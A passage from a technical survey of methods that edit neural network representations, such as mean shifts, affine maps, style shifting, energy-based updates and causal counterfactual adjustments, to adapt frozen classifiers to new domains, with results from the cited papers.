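With one neuron this is $\sigma_s/\sigma_t$. In the example, the average squared distance is 10 for $w = \tfrac12$ and 18 for $w = -\tfrac12$, so only the positive solution meets the requirement.

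If we require only equal means, the smallest change is a shift by $\mu_s - \mu_t$, with $W$ equal to the identity matrix. This is the mean shift with a multiplier of 1 on every neuron. *IDANI*'s default, with multipliers of up to 8 on 50 neurons, is far from minimal in this sense.

The affine map is also connected to *optimal transport*, the theory of how to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement. If both sets of vectors are Gaussian (bell-shaped), the affine map is the way to do this that moves the vectors the smallest total squared distance. Real representations may not be Gaussian, though. If the film reviews form two separate clusters and the airline reviews form one, the edited film reviews will match the airline reviews' mean and covariance but still form two clusters.

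"Minimal" refers to the distance between vectors, not the meaning of the text. Using the map assumes that the domain shift moved and stretched the cloud of vectors without rotating it. No unlabelled data can confirm this, because a map that also reverses the cloud fits the means and covariances equally well.

### How the affine map changes the classifier

With a linear head, the score of an edited representation is

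$$w \cdot T(h) + b = (W^\top w)\cdot h + \text{constant}.$$

The affine map is equivalent to changing the head's weights as well as its threshold, so unlike the mean shift, it can change the order of the inputs. Suppose the head gives two neurons equal weight, but the first varies four times as widely among film reviews as among airline reviews. Measured from the target mean, one review has the values $(4, -1)$ and another has $(0, 2)$, so the first scores higher, 3 against 2. The map divides the first neuron by four, which gives $(1, -1)$ and $(0, 2)$, and the second review then scores higher, 2 against 0. This is an improvement if the extra variation comes from something specific to films, such as how violent the plot is, but if film reviewers simply have stronger opinions, the map suppresses information the classifier needs.

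The edited classifier is still linear in $h$, so a linear head trained on enough labelled target data could do anything the edit can, but the map needs no labels.

Matching the covariance needs more data than shifting the mean. For 768 neurons, the covariance matrix has 295,296 distinct entries, while the mean has 768. The formula also inverts $\Sigma_t$, which requires at least 769 target inputs, and in practice many more for a stable estimate. The 32 examples that are enough for FOA's source statistics would leave nearly all directions of the covariance undetermined.

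### What happened in the bias experiments

Singh and colleagues tested their maps on biased classifiers, not on an unfamiliar domain. In the first experiment, the task was to predict a person's profession, out of 28, from a short biography. A small network predicted the person's gender from the biography's representation with 96.8% accuracy, and the map moved the representations classified as male onto the distribution of the women's. The researchers then trained a new profession classifier on the edited representations.

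They measured bias by the gap in true positive rates between men and women. For surgeons, for instance, the gap is the difference between the share of male surgeons and the share of female surgeons whom the classifier labels correctly. The table gives the root mean square of this gap over all professions, followed by accuracy.

| Encoder | Gap, unedited | Gap, mean matched | Gap, mean and covariance matched | Accuracy, in the same order |
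|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.093 | 79.9%, 79.7%, 78.5% |
| GPT-2 | 0.168 | 0.094 | 0.070 | 67.6%, 67.0%, 66.0% |
| Llama2-7b | 0.143 | 0.139 | 0.085 | 78.6%, 79.7%, 78.3% |

For BERT and Llama2, matching the means did little, but also matching the covariances cut the gap by about 40% and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Much of the information about gender evidently lay in the spread of the vectors rather than their average. Consistent with this, after the full map, about 52% of a biography's 128 nearest neighbours shared its gender, which is what chance would give, since 52% of the biographies describe men. If domains behave like gender, a mean shift may leave much of the difference between film and airline reviews.

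The second experiment is less encouraging. Here the two groups were tweets in African-American English and tweets in Standard American English, and the task was to predict sentiment. Singh and colleagues kept the dialects and sentiments balanced overall but varied how strongly they went together. When half of the tweets in each dialect were positive, the edits did almost no damage: accuracy was 84.5% before, 84.5% after matching the means, and 83.8% after matching the covariances too. When 95% of the African-American English tweets were positive, and therefore only 5% of the others, accuracy fell from 90.7% to 64.7% with either map. (These figures come from the appendix. The main text gives somewhat different accuracies but the same pattern, and calls the effect moderate.)

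Part of this loss is intended. The unedited classifier's accuracy rose from 84.5% to 90.7% as the association got stronger, which suggests that it used dialect as a clue to sentiment. If the edit had removed only that clue, accuracy should have returned to near 84.5%. Instead it fell twenty points below that. An outdated head can't be the reason, because a new classifier was trained after the edit.

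The likely reason is label shift. If sentiment and dialect each move the average vector separately, the difference between the two group means is

$$\text{dialect difference} + (0.95 - 0.05)\times\text{sentiment difference}.$$

Matching the means removes the dialect difference, but it also removes 90% of the sentiment difference. The same would happen to an airline classifier if most film reviews were favourable and most airline reviews were complaints. Matching the covariances doesn't help, because the map can't separate the part of the difference that comes from the labels from the rest.

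### Training the maps jointly across layers

More recent work on affine maps mostly aims to control what generative models produce. In *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out that even a simple translation can move activations outside the range the model was trained on. Their method, LinEAS, gives each neuron $i$ its own scale and offset, $T(h)_i = \omega_i h_i + b_i$, at several layers at once.

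Earlier methods fitted each layer's map separately. But an edit at layer 3 also changes the input to layer 4, so a map for layer 4 based on the old activations corrects a difference that may already have shrunk. Lin-AcT, the closest earlier method, partly avoids this by fitting the maps in order and recomputing the activations after each one, but it still doesn't account for each map's effect on later layers. Rodríguez and colleagues train all the maps together. At each layer, they sort each neuron's values for the two sets of texts, compare the sorted lists position by position, and adjust the scales and offsets to reduce the total mismatch. This comparison covers each neuron's whole distribution, but not how neurons vary together.

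LinEAS can also add a penalty that keeps most neurons unchanged unless moving them reduces the mismatch enough. *IDANI* instead chooses which neurons to change with a ranking and a fixed $k$. Unlike the ranking, the penalty accounts for an edit's effect on later layers, but it does not account for any classification task. With only 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences, LinEAS without the penalty reduced the toxicity of text from Gemma2-2B, a small language model, by a factor of 5.5. The experiments concern generated text and images, so it is unknown whether joint training would help a frozen classifier on unfamiliar data.

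### Giving each image the style of a source domain

The affine map describes the target domain as a single cloud of vectors, which takes many inputs to measure. *Test-Time Style Shifting* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2023) instead uses statistics computed from a single image. It edits the image's representation partway through a convolutional network, where it is still a stack of *channels* rather than one vector. Each channel is a grid of numbers that records how strongly some pattern appears at each place in the image. Each grid holds many numbers, so one image is enough to compute a mean and a standard deviation for every channel.

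Earlier research on style transfer had found that these means and deviations reflect an image's style, such as whether it is a photograph or a drawing. The arrangement of values within each grid reflects more of what the image depicts. The method replaces the means and deviations and keeps the arrangement:

1. Compute the channel means and deviations of every training image, join them into one style vector $\Phi$, and average these vectors over each of the $N$ source domains. This gives the centres $\Phi_1, \dots, \Phi_N$, whose average is $\bar\Phi$.
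2. Compute the style vector $\Phi(x)$ of the test image and check whether it is unusually far from the centres:
$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\|\Phi(x) - \Phi_n\| \;>\; \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\|\bar\Phi - \Phi_n\|.$$
3. If it is, find the nearest centre, with means $\mu_n$ and deviations $\sigma_n$, and replace the image's channels $a$ with
$$\tilde{a} = \sigma_n\,\frac{a - \mu(a)}{\sigma(a)} + \mu_n.$$
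If it is not, leave the image alone.
4. Pass the result through the remaining layers.

Step 3 has the same form as the one-neuron formula above, but the mean and deviation here are computed across the positions in one image rather than across many images. For example, a channel with the values 1 and 3 has a mean of 2 and a deviation of 1. If the nearest centre has a mean of 10 and a deviation of 4, the values become 6 and 14.

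Every shifted image lands exactly on the centre for its domain, so the edit doesn't reproduce the variety of styles within the source domain. Real photographs, for example, vary around the photographic centre. The method assumes that the channel statistics contain little that the classifier needs. It requires access to an early layer and a short list of source statistics, but it doesn't require a batch or any change to the classifier.

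### Where style shifting helped

The main test used PACS, a collection of images from seven classes in four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. Park and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a small, widely used image network, on three styles and tested it on the fourth. With ordinary training, style shifting raised average accuracy from 77.6% to 79.2%. Nearly all the gain came from sketches, where accuracy rose from 65.7% to 72.0%. Accuracy on each of the other styles changed by no more than half a point. Sketches are also the style furthest from the others in channel statistics.

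The pattern was similar for networks trained with artificial style changes. MixStyle, which blends the channel statistics of training images, reached 83.0% alone and 84.3% with style shifting. On Office-Home, a dataset with smaller style differences, the gain was under 0.1 points.

The largest gains came from networks trained on only one style. Across three training methods, style shifting raised average accuracy on the other three styles by 7.5 to 7.9 points, for example from 52.8% to 60.4% with MixStyle. With only one training style, the right-hand side of the distance rule is zero, so every image is shifted.

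Style shifting did not help reliably when style and class were correlated in training. In one setup, each training style contained only two or three of the seven classes. Style shifting changed accuracy from 48.8% to 48.7% with MixStyle and from 40.3% to 39.5% with DSU, another method that varies styles in training. In this case, moving an unfamiliar image to the nearest style gives it a style that the network has seen with only a few of the classes. Park and colleagues' remedy, *style balancing*, changes the styles of some training images so that each class appears in each source style, but it has to happen during training.

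The distance rule has a fairly small effect on accuracy. With MixStyle and style balancing, accuracy was 83.1% without shifting, 84.7% with every image shifted, and 84.6% with the default $\alpha$ of 3. An $\alpha$ of 2 would have given 85.0%, and the gain had disappeared by $\alpha = 5$. Park and colleagues conclude that any value of $\alpha$ does at least as well as no shifting. This holds for these averages, but with DSU, shifting every image gave 83.6%, slightly below the 83.8% without shifting. The rule mostly helps with photographs and art, where accuracy falls slightly when every image is shifted.

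Leaving some inputs alone mattered much more in the language-model part of *Representation Surgery*, where Singh and colleagues used the affine map to make GPT-2 produce less toxic text. They measured how well the edited model still predicted Wikipedia text by perplexity, which is lower for better predictions. Perplexity was 22.6 before the edit, 24.2 when they moved only the vectors closer to the toxic average, and 54.0 when they moved all of them.

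### Why the layer matters

The most informative style-shifting experiment varied which of ResNet-18's four blocks of layers the shift came after. Average accuracy was 83.1% without shifting, and 83.6%, 84.6% and 84.4% with shifting after the first, second and third blocks. Shifting after the fourth block reduced it to 20.2%, not far above the 14% expected from random guessing among seven classes.

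Park and colleagues explain that images cluster by domain in the early layers and by class in the last. The structure of the network suggests a more direct reason. A standard ResNet-18 averages each channel over its grid after the fourth block, and these averages are the final representation. Overwriting the channel means at that point gives every image moved to the same centre the same representation, so the head must predict the same class for all of them.

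The mean shift avoids this collapse because it subtracts the average of the whole target domain rather than each input's own average, which preserves the differences between inputs. The result is still a reason for caution about editing the last layer, because the encoder has by then arranged the vectors largely by class, making it harder to change the domain without also changing the class.

### Following an energy function

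A mean and a covariance describe only part of a distribution. Xiao, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-Based Test Sample Adaptation for Domain Generalization*, trained a small network to represent all of it. This network, the *energy function* $E$, takes a representation and returns a single number, which is low for vectors that resemble the source data and high for others. It corresponds to a probability density,

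$$p(h) = \frac{e^{-E(h)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. $Z$ is practically impossible to compute, but the method doesn't need it. To make a vector more like the source data, one only needs to know in which direction the energy falls.

Starting from the representation of a test image, the method repeats the update

$$h^{i+1} = h^i - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\nabla E(h^i) + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \lambda).$$

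Each step of Langevin dynamics moves the vector slightly towards lower energy and adds a little random noise. The step size is $\lambda$. Because the slope of $E$ differs from place to place, the vectors of two images can move in quite different directions.

Xiao and colleagues train a separate energy function and head for each source domain, on top of a shared encoder. To train the pair for photographs, they take representations from the other source domains, such as paintings and cartoons, and move them towards photographs with the update above. Training then does four things:

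- It teaches the head to classify real photographs.
- It lowers the energy of real photographs.
- It raises the energy of the moved paintings and cartoons, so that the energy function learns to tell them from real photographs.
- It adjusts the energy function so that the moved vectors end up with low energy and the head classifies them correctly.

The network thus learns on known domains what it will later have to do on an unknown one. The method therefore requires several labelled source domains, and it cannot be added to an existing classifier without further training. At test time it needs only one image. It moves the image's representation towards each source domain in turn and averages the predictions of the corresponding heads.

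### Keeping the class while the vector moves

If Langevin dynamics runs long enough, it produces a random draw from the source distribution, regardless of where it started. The edit would then be worthless, because each film review would receive the vector of a random airline review.

To prevent this, Xiao and colleagues compute a second vector $z$ from the original representation and hold it fixed throughout the steps. The energy function takes both $h$ and $z$ as input. During training, they push $z$ towards a version computed from the average representation of the image's true class, so that $z$ carries information about the class. The energy is then low only for vectors that resemble source data and fit $z$. The true class of a test image is unknown, so $z$ must be computed from the image alone.

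The table shows accuracy before adaptation and after 20 and 50 steps. DomainNet is a large image collection with 345 classes. PHEME contains tweets about five news events, and the classifier labels each tweet as rumour or not.

| Data | Encoder | Unadapted | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | ResNet-18 | 83.33 | 84.92 | 85.10 |
| PACS | ResNet-50 | 86.05 | 87.70 | 88.12 |
| Office-Home | ResNet-18 | 65.01 | 66.31 | 66.75 |
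| Office-Home | ResNet-50 | 70.44 | 72.07 | 72.25 |
| DomainNet | ResNet-50 | 42.90 | 44.66 | 44.98 |
| PHEME | DistilBERT | 75.4 | 76.5 | 76.9 |

The gains after 50 steps are between 1.5 and 2.1 points on every collection, including the text one, and are far more even than those of *IDANI*. The unadapted figures come from the same trained networks with the same averaging over heads, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But the gains are modest for 50 steps of editing. On PACS with a ResNet-18, style shifting reached 84.6% with a single edit to each image, when combined with MixStyle and style balancing. The two methods train their networks differently, so a difference of half a point or less is weak evidence of which edit is better.

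Each step requires the gradient of the energy function. With three source domains and 20 steps, this takes 60 gradient computations per image, or more if one draws several values of $z$. That is less computation than 60 passes through the whole network, because the energy function has only three layers and the encoder runs once. Xiao and colleagues still list the extra time, in training and in use, as a limitation, and they chose 20 steps as a compromise.

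Taking more steps can also reduce accuracy. With art as the unfamiliar style, the energy fell and accuracy rose for about the first 80 steps, then accuracy declined slightly. Xiao and colleagues suspected that the vectors were losing information about their class because $z$ described it imperfectly. They repeated the experiment with a $z$ computed from the average of each image's true class, which is impossible in real use. Accuracy then kept rising and levelled off after about 100 steps.

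This supports their explanation, but it also shows that the method is circular, because it computes $z$ from the same unfamiliar representation that is hard for the head to classify. If the encoder represents a painted dog much as it would a horse, $z$ may well describe a horse, and the updates will then move the vector towards photographs of horses. The edited vector would have low energy, and the classifier might be more confident in the wrong answer than before.

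## When is an edited representation really a counterfactual?

An edited vector can have low energy, or the right mean and covariance, and still represent the wrong source example. For instance, the edited vector for a painting of a dog can end up among the vectors for photographs of horses. Such a vector is not a counterfactual under Pearl's definition, which concerns what would have happened to one particular input rather than what source inputs look like in general.

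### Pearl's three steps

Pearl starts from a *structural causal model*, a set of equations for how each variable arises from its causes and from background circumstances that the model leaves unexplained. A simple version for reviews is $h = m(d, u)$. Here $d$ is the domain and $u$ is everything particular to one review, such as how satisfied the writer was and how bluntly they write. To find the vector the same review would have had in the source domain, one takes three steps:

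1. **Abduction:** infer $u$ from the observed $h$ and $d$.
2. **Action:** change $d$ from films to airlines and leave $u$ alone.
3. **Prediction:** recompute $h$ from the new $d$ and the old $u$.

Abduction requires a representation that retains $u$. If the encoder maps two reviews with different opinions to the same vector, several values of $u$ fit that vector, and the procedure returns a range of counterfactuals instead of one. Action requires deciding what belongs to the domain. If film reviewers write longer texts than passengers do, length could be part of $u$, in which case it should stay the same, or a consequence of $d$, in which case it should change. Prediction requires knowing how $u$ determines the vector in the source domain.

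The mean shift can pass this test under strict conditions. Suppose the domain only adds a constant, so that $h = \mu_d + u$, and $u$ averages zero in both domains. Abduction gives $u = h - \mu_t$, and prediction gives $\mu_s + u = h + (\mu_s - \mu_t)$, which is the mean shift with a multiplier of 1 on every neuron. This model does not justify *IDANI*'s larger multipliers. Its zero-average assumption also fails if one domain has more satisfied writers than the other, because satisfaction is part of $u$.

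### Two maps that fit the same data

De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, give an example with a single number. In one domain its values lie evenly between 0 and 1, and in the other evenly between 1 and 2. Call these the target and the source. Two maps turn the target distribution exactly into the source distribution:

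$$T(x) = x + 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad T(x) = 2 - x.$$

Adding 1 sends 0.8 to 1.8, while reflecting about 1 sends it to 1.2. If the head predicts "positive" above 1.5, the same input is positive under the first map and negative under the second. The affine map resolves this ambiguity by making the smallest change; more unlabelled data would not resolve it.

The usual remedy is to assume that changing the domain preserves rank. An input at the 80th percentile of the target then maps to the 80th percentile of the source, which leaves only the map that adds 1. This is an assumption about the world and can be wrong. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues compare it to the assumption in epidemiology that exposure to a risk factor never protects anyone from the disease.

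Preserving rank also requires $u$ to have the same distribution in both domains. Suppose 70% of film reviews are favourable but only 30% of airline reviews are, and some neuron orders reviews perfectly by satisfaction. A map that preserves rank would then turn a film review at the 40th percentile, which is favourable, into an airline review at the 40th percentile, which is a complaint.

With 768 neurons there is no single ranking to preserve, so De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues use optimal transport to define one. They treat each domain's vectors as the result of moving $u$ as little as possible, and prove that this determines the counterfactual if $u$ is independent of the domain, the distributions are smooth enough, and the distribution of $u$ is fixed in advance. They tested the method on predicting the rest of an ellipse from one point on it. Their model had an average error of 0.76%,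 compared with 607% for an earlier model. Without optimal transport, their model's error was 2.3%, so transport accounts for only a small part of the improvement. They also edited chest X-rays, where there are no true counterfactuals to compare with, and warn that good scores on such images are not evidence of causal validity.

"As little as possible" doesn't settle the matter in many dimensions either. The affine map moves target vectors directly to the source, while De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues' construction goes back to $u$ first. If everything is Gaussian and $u$ has independent components of equal variance, going through $u$ gives the matrix

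$$W = \Sigma_s^{1/2}\,\Sigma_t^{-1/2}.$$

This also matches the source mean and covariance, but it equals the affine map's matrix only if the two sets of vectors have the same principal axes. Otherwise, two reasonable rules for minimal change give the same film review different airline counterparts.

### Assuming that domains differ in only a few ways

Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Characterizing Domain Counterfactuals For Invertible Latent Causal Models*, from David Inouye's group at Purdue University, ask what an input would have looked like in another domain. They assume that independent noise $\epsilon$ produces hidden causal variables through a function $f_d$, which depends on the domain, and that a shared function $g$ turns those variables into the input. All the functions are invertible, so Pearl's three steps become one formula:

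$$x_{d \to d'} = g \circ f_{d'} \circ f_d^{-1} \circ g^{-1}(x).$$

Reading from right to left, $g^{-1}$ and $f_d^{-1}$ recover the noise, $f_{d'}$ applies the other domain's mechanism, and $g$ produces the new input.

Their most useful theorem is that one can get the counterfactuals right without finding the true hidden variables. Suppose we replace $g$ with $g \circ h_1^{-1}$ and every $f_d$ with $h_1 \circ f_d \circ h_2$, for suitable invertible functions $h_1$ and $h_2$. The hidden variables may change completely, but every counterfactual stays the same because $h_1$ and $h_2$ cancel in the formula. They cancel only because all domains share them. The reflection in the one-number example reverses the noise in one domain but not the other, so it changes the counterfactual.

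Matching the distributions leaves that freedom, so Zhou and colleagues also assume that the domains differ in only $k$ of the $m$ hidden variables. They bound the counterfactual error by two terms. One measures how badly the model fits the observed distributions. The other is the worst counterfactual error among models that fit them perfectly, and its upper bound shrinks as $k$ falls towards the true number. They also prove that one can always rewrite such a model so that only the last $k$ variables differ between domains. With six variables, two of which differ, this means fitting one model instead of 15.

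The assumption narrows the choice but still leaves more than one option. Even with $k = 1$, reversing the sign of the last noise variable in only one domain would change the counterfactuals but not the distributions, because the noise is symmetric.

Sparsity made a large difference in practice. Zhou and colleagues trained image models on data with domain labels but no class labels. They used separate classifiers to check whether a counterfactual image had changed domain and kept its class.

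| Images | Class kept, no sparsity | Class kept, sparse | Domain changed, no sparsity | Domain changed, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured, rotated digits | 59.6% | 73.0% | 92.7% | 94.5% |
| 3D Shapes | 32.6% | 65.0% | 80.9% | 96.7% |
| Causal3DIdent | 48.8% | 79.7% | 92.2% | 84.2% |

Without sparsity, most edited images looked like they came from the new domain, but between 40% and 67% of them lost their class. Someone who checked only the domain would have missed this. In a simulation where the domains differed in two variables, a model that allowed only one to change gave the best counterfactuals, although it could not match the distributions.

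*IDANI*'s restriction to 50 neurons is a different assumption, because a neuron is not a hidden causal variable. The topic of a review is one such variable, and it may affect all 768 neurons. An encoder that discards information also violates the invertibility assumption, at least with respect to the original text.

### When the data record the factor

The problem is easier when someone has recorded the factor to change, such as a patient's age or the colour of an image. Chaibub Neto (2020), in *Towards causality-aware predictions in static anticausal machine learning tasks*, proposed a method for this case. "Anticausal" means that the label causes the features, as Parkinson's disease causes a tremor. The recorded factor $C$ is a confounder: it goes with the label $Y$ and also affects the feature $X$. In the linear version,

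$$X = aY + cC + U,$$

where $U$ is noise. The method has three parts:

1. On the training data, regress each feature on the label and the confounder together. This gives an estimate $\hat c$ of the confounder's own effect.
2. Subtract $\hat c\,C$ from each training feature and train a classifier on the results.
3. Subtract $\hat c\,C$ from each test feature, with the same $\hat c$, and apply the classifier.

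The third part uses each test input's confounder but not its label. Full abduction would require the label, since $U = X - aY - cC$. The method doesn't need to separate $U$ from $aY$, because it uses only their sum, $X^* = aY + U$, which it gets by subtracting $cC$ from $X$.

Pearl's action step sets the confounder $C$ to a chosen value. Chaibub Neto instead removes $C$ from the equation for $X$ and leaves everything else unchanged. The difference matters when $C$ also causes the label. If we set every patient's age to 40, a full causal model would also change who has the disease, but a diagnostic classifier has to predict the disease that patients actually have.

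When the affine map matched the dialects in tweets, it also removed most of the sentiment. Regressing on both variables solves this problem by separating the confounder's own effect from differences that come from the labels. But the regression can estimate that effect only if $C$ varies in the labelled data. If $C$ is the domain and every labelled review is about an airline, it doesn't vary, so the method can't replace *IDANI* in the setting for which *IDANI* was designed.

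### Why the test features need adjusting too

A common approach is to remove the confounder's influence from the training data alone, in the hope that the classifier then never learns to use it. Chaibub Neto, Snyder and colleagues (2020), in *Stable predictions for health related anticausal prediction tasks affected by selection biases*, show why this is not enough. Let the prediction be $\hat Y = \beta X$, where $\beta$ is fixed after training. On unadjusted test features,

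$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat Y, Y) = \beta\,\big[a\operatorname{Var}(Y) + c\operatorname{Cov}(Y, C)\big].$$

If $a = c = \operatorname{Var}(Y) = \beta = 1$ and the covariance of label and confounder is 0.8, the prediction's covariance with the label is $1 + 0.8 = 1.8$. If the covariance of label and confounder reverses to −0.8 at test time, the prediction's covariance falls to $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$. How the classifier was trained makes no difference here, because the confounder is still in the test features. After the adjustment, the second term disappears and the prediction's covariance with the label is 1 in both cases.

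Covariance is only one part of the error, however. The expected squared error is

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) + \beta^2\operatorname{Var}(X) - 2\beta\operatorname{Cov}(X, Y),$$

and with a weight of exactly 1 the changes in the last two terms cancel. With the weights that least squares would actually choose, they don't. The table works this out for $\operatorname{Var}(C) = \operatorname{Var}(U) = 1$.

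| Features adjusted | Learned weight | Error, association 0.8 | Error, association −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.30 | 1.06 |
| Training only | 0.50 | 0.35 | 1.15 |
| Training and test | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Always predicting the average label gives an error of 1, so after the reversal the top two rows are worse than ignoring the feature. Adjusting only the training features doesn't help here because the model has just one feature. With several, it could at least move weight away from those that mostly reflect the confounder. But when the association stays at 0.8, adjusting both sets raises the error from 0.30 to 0.50, because the confounder was useful information.

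Chaibub Neto and colleagues found the same stability advantage in real data. They classified people as having Parkinson's disease or not, using features that a neural network had learned from accelerometer recordings, and treated age as the confounder. When the association between age and disease reversed in the test set, performance fell considerably less when they adjusted the features in both the training and test sets than with matching, with reweighting, or with adjusting the training features alone.

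### Colour as a confounder in images

Chaibub Neto (2020) argues in *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models* that the linear model suits the last hidden layer of a neural network. The final layer of an accurate network is a linear classifier, so training has already given the features a roughly linear relation to the label.

This supports the linear term for the label more than the term for the confounder. With two labels and two colours, each neuron has four group averages, but the regression fits them with only three parameters. It assumes that turning a digit from green to red changes the neuron's activation by the same amount for both labels, which may not be true even if the classifier is accurate.

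Chaibub Neto's experiment classified handwritten digits as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). In the training set, 98% of the low digits were green and 98% of the high digits were red. In the six test sets, this share was 98%, 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%. A classifier that used only colour would therefore score 98% on the first test set and 10% on the last. Chaibub Neto adjusted the network's 16 final features and repeated the experiment with 100 different colourings.

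The unadjusted classifier became steadily less accurate as the share fell, while the adjusted classifier's accuracy stayed high on all six test sets. But on the sets with shares of 98% and 90%, the adjusted classifier was less accurate than the unadjusted one, because it could no longer use colour. Balancing the colours in the training set helped on its own, but accuracy still fell much more under strong shifts than with the full adjustment.

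The regression could separate colour from label only because about 1,200 of the 60,000 training images had the unusual colour for their class. Chaibub Neto also suggests checking that the adjusted prediction is uncorrelated with the confounder after accounting for the true label. Almost no correlation remained here, but the check requires some labelled test data.

### Comparing edited vectors with rewritten texts

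Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, define counterfactual text representations in Pearl's terms and compare them with real rewritten texts. They want to explain classifiers, not adapt them, but the edit is similar. To change an attribute such as the gender of the person in a text, they split the BERT vector into a part $h^{\parallel}$, which a linear classifier could use to predict the attribute, and the rest, $h^{\perp}$. For an attribute with two values, $h^{\parallel}$ is a single direction, the one that connects the two group means. They keep $h^{\perp}$ and replace $h^{\parallel}$ with

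$$\tilde h^{\parallel} = W_z h^{\perp} + b_z,$$

a linear prediction fitted on real texts that have the new value $z$. A text about a man thus gets the gender component one would expect in a text about a woman that is otherwise similar.

To justify this in Pearl's framework, Lemberger and Saillenfest assume that the vectors are Gaussian for each attribute value and that the attribute affects only $h^{\parallel}$. They also assume separate noise for each value of the attribute. This is debatable, because if a text about a man has an unusually strong gender component, its counterpart about a woman might have one too. With separate noise, the first text's deviation can't be used to predict the counterpart's, so the best guess is the average. They reject shared noise because it implies a fixed geometric relation that nothing in the way people write would justify. Their argument is reasonable,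 but both models can produce the same distributions, so choosing between them is a matter of judgment, as it was with adding 1 and reflecting. Their edited vector is the average of the possible counterfactuals, and adding random variation back did not significantly improve the results.

They built a collection of 40,000 short texts from templates, each about a named person in one of five moods. They rewrote each text to be about a person of a different gender or race by changing the name and, where necessary, the pronouns. They trained a linear classifier to predict the mood, both on balanced data and on skewed data in which, for example, 80% of the joyful texts but only 20% of the others were about women. The table compares the classifier's predictions for the rewritten texts with its predictions for the edited and unedited vectors. The distances are between predicted mood probabilities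 and range from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

| Attribute and training data | Same mood for edited and rewritten | Distance, edited to rewritten | Distance, unedited to rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, balanced | 82.7% | 0.158 | 0.159 |
| Gender, skewed | 71.8% | 0.237 | 0.225 |
| Race, balanced | 82.9% | 0.161 | 0.161 |
| Race, skewed | 73.9% | 0.228 | 0.192 |

The agreement of 72% to 83% looks less good when one compares the last two columns. On balanced data, the edit brought the mood predictions no closer to those for the rewritten text than leaving the vector alone would have, and on skewed data it moved them further away. The edit did change the attribute, since classifiers for gender and race gave the same answer for edited and rewritten texts in 91% to 95% of cases. Part of the mismatch may come from the rewrites, because replacing "Heidi" with "Hugh" changes more than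 gender. But the larger errors on skewed data are what one would expect if the direction for gender also contained some information about mood.

Lemberger and Saillenfest attribute the errors on skewed data to a small share of the texts. For the 66% of texts with the smallest errors, the real and estimated effects of changing gender had a correlation above 0.75. But identifying those texts requires the rewritten versions, which a user would not have.

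The method did better on restaurant reviews that people had rewritten by hand. When the food went from bad to good, the predicted rating rose by 1.83 stars with the rewritten reviews and by 2.15 with the edited vectors. For service the figures were 1.36 and 2.02, and for noise 0.73 and 0.53. These average estimates had the right sign but were off by up to about half. For individual reviews, the average error was 0.71 to 0.81, depending on how the method treated reviews that didn't mention the aspect. Using another real review with the desired properties gave an average error of 0.81, and random guesses gave 0.93.

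### What a few imperfect pairs can add

In the one-number example, a single pair would have been enough to rule out the reflection. Knowing that 0.8 in the target corresponds to roughly 1.7 in the source would suffice, even though the true answer is 1.8. *From Invariant Representations to Invariant Data* (Bai, Ji and colleagues, 2025), also from Inouye's group, shows how much a few such pairs can help. A pair might be X-rays of one patient from two machines, or a photograph and a copy with an edited background.

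Their method, Noisy Counterfactual Matching, uses the pairs to train a linear head rather than to build a map. The head's weights $\theta$ must satisfy $\theta \cdot \delta = 0$, where $\delta$ is the difference between the two vectors in a pair, so that both members get the same score. Each perfect pair whose difference points in a new direction stops the head from using one more unreliable direction. Imperfect pairs also differ in ways that matter for the label, so enforcing every constraint would discard useful information. Bai and colleagues therefore apply the constraint only to the $r$ directions that account for most of the differences. Setting $r$ too low leaves some unreliable directions unconstrained, while setting it too high removes useful ones.

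For linear models, the error in a new domain is provably at most the training error plus a term that grows with the mismatch between the removed directions and the truly unreliable ones. The proof assumes that domains never differ in anything that causes the label. In a simulation with 20 unreliable dimensions out of 100, 20 perfect counterfactual pairs were enough to match a classifier trained on the new domain. Slightly noisy pairs worked as well, but very noisy ones did not.

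Bai and colleagues also trained heads on frozen vectors from CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space. On coloured digits, ordinary training gave 85.2% accuracy under the training conditions and 9.3% in a new domain where colour was misleading. Training with pairs gave 74.0% and 69.3%, so it again reduced accuracy when nothing shifted. LISA, which trains on mixtures of examples, also reached 69.3% in the new domain, without any pairs. On Waterbirds, where most birds appear against a typical background, pairs raised accuracy on the group of images with the lowest accuracy from 78.1% to 81.2%.

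Accuracy depended heavily on the quality of the pairs. When Bai and colleagues instead paired each Waterbirds image with its nearest neighbour, accuracy on that group was 52.1%. With random pairs it was 26.9%, far below the result with no pairs. On PACS, however, nearest-neighbour pairs raised accuracy from 93.7% to 95.3%, while random pairs lowered it to 65.3%.

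## Can one remove the unreliable features instead of replacing them?

Bai and colleagues used pairs of inputs to find directions that a new head should ignore. One can do something similar for an existing classifier by deleting the unreliable part of each representation before it reaches the head. This requires less knowledge than a counterfactual edit, because the user has to know which part of the vector reflects the domain but not what value that part would have had in the source domain.

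### What deletion does to a representation

Suppose a direction $v$ of length 1 separates airline reviews from film reviews. The component of a representation along it is $h \cdot v$, which averages 4 for airline reviews and −3 for film reviews. One film review has a component of −2, which is one above the film average. The mean shift adds 7 and gives 5, one above the airline average. Deletion subtracts the whole component,

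$$\hat h = h - (h \cdot v)\,v,$$

which leaves 0 for this review and for every other.

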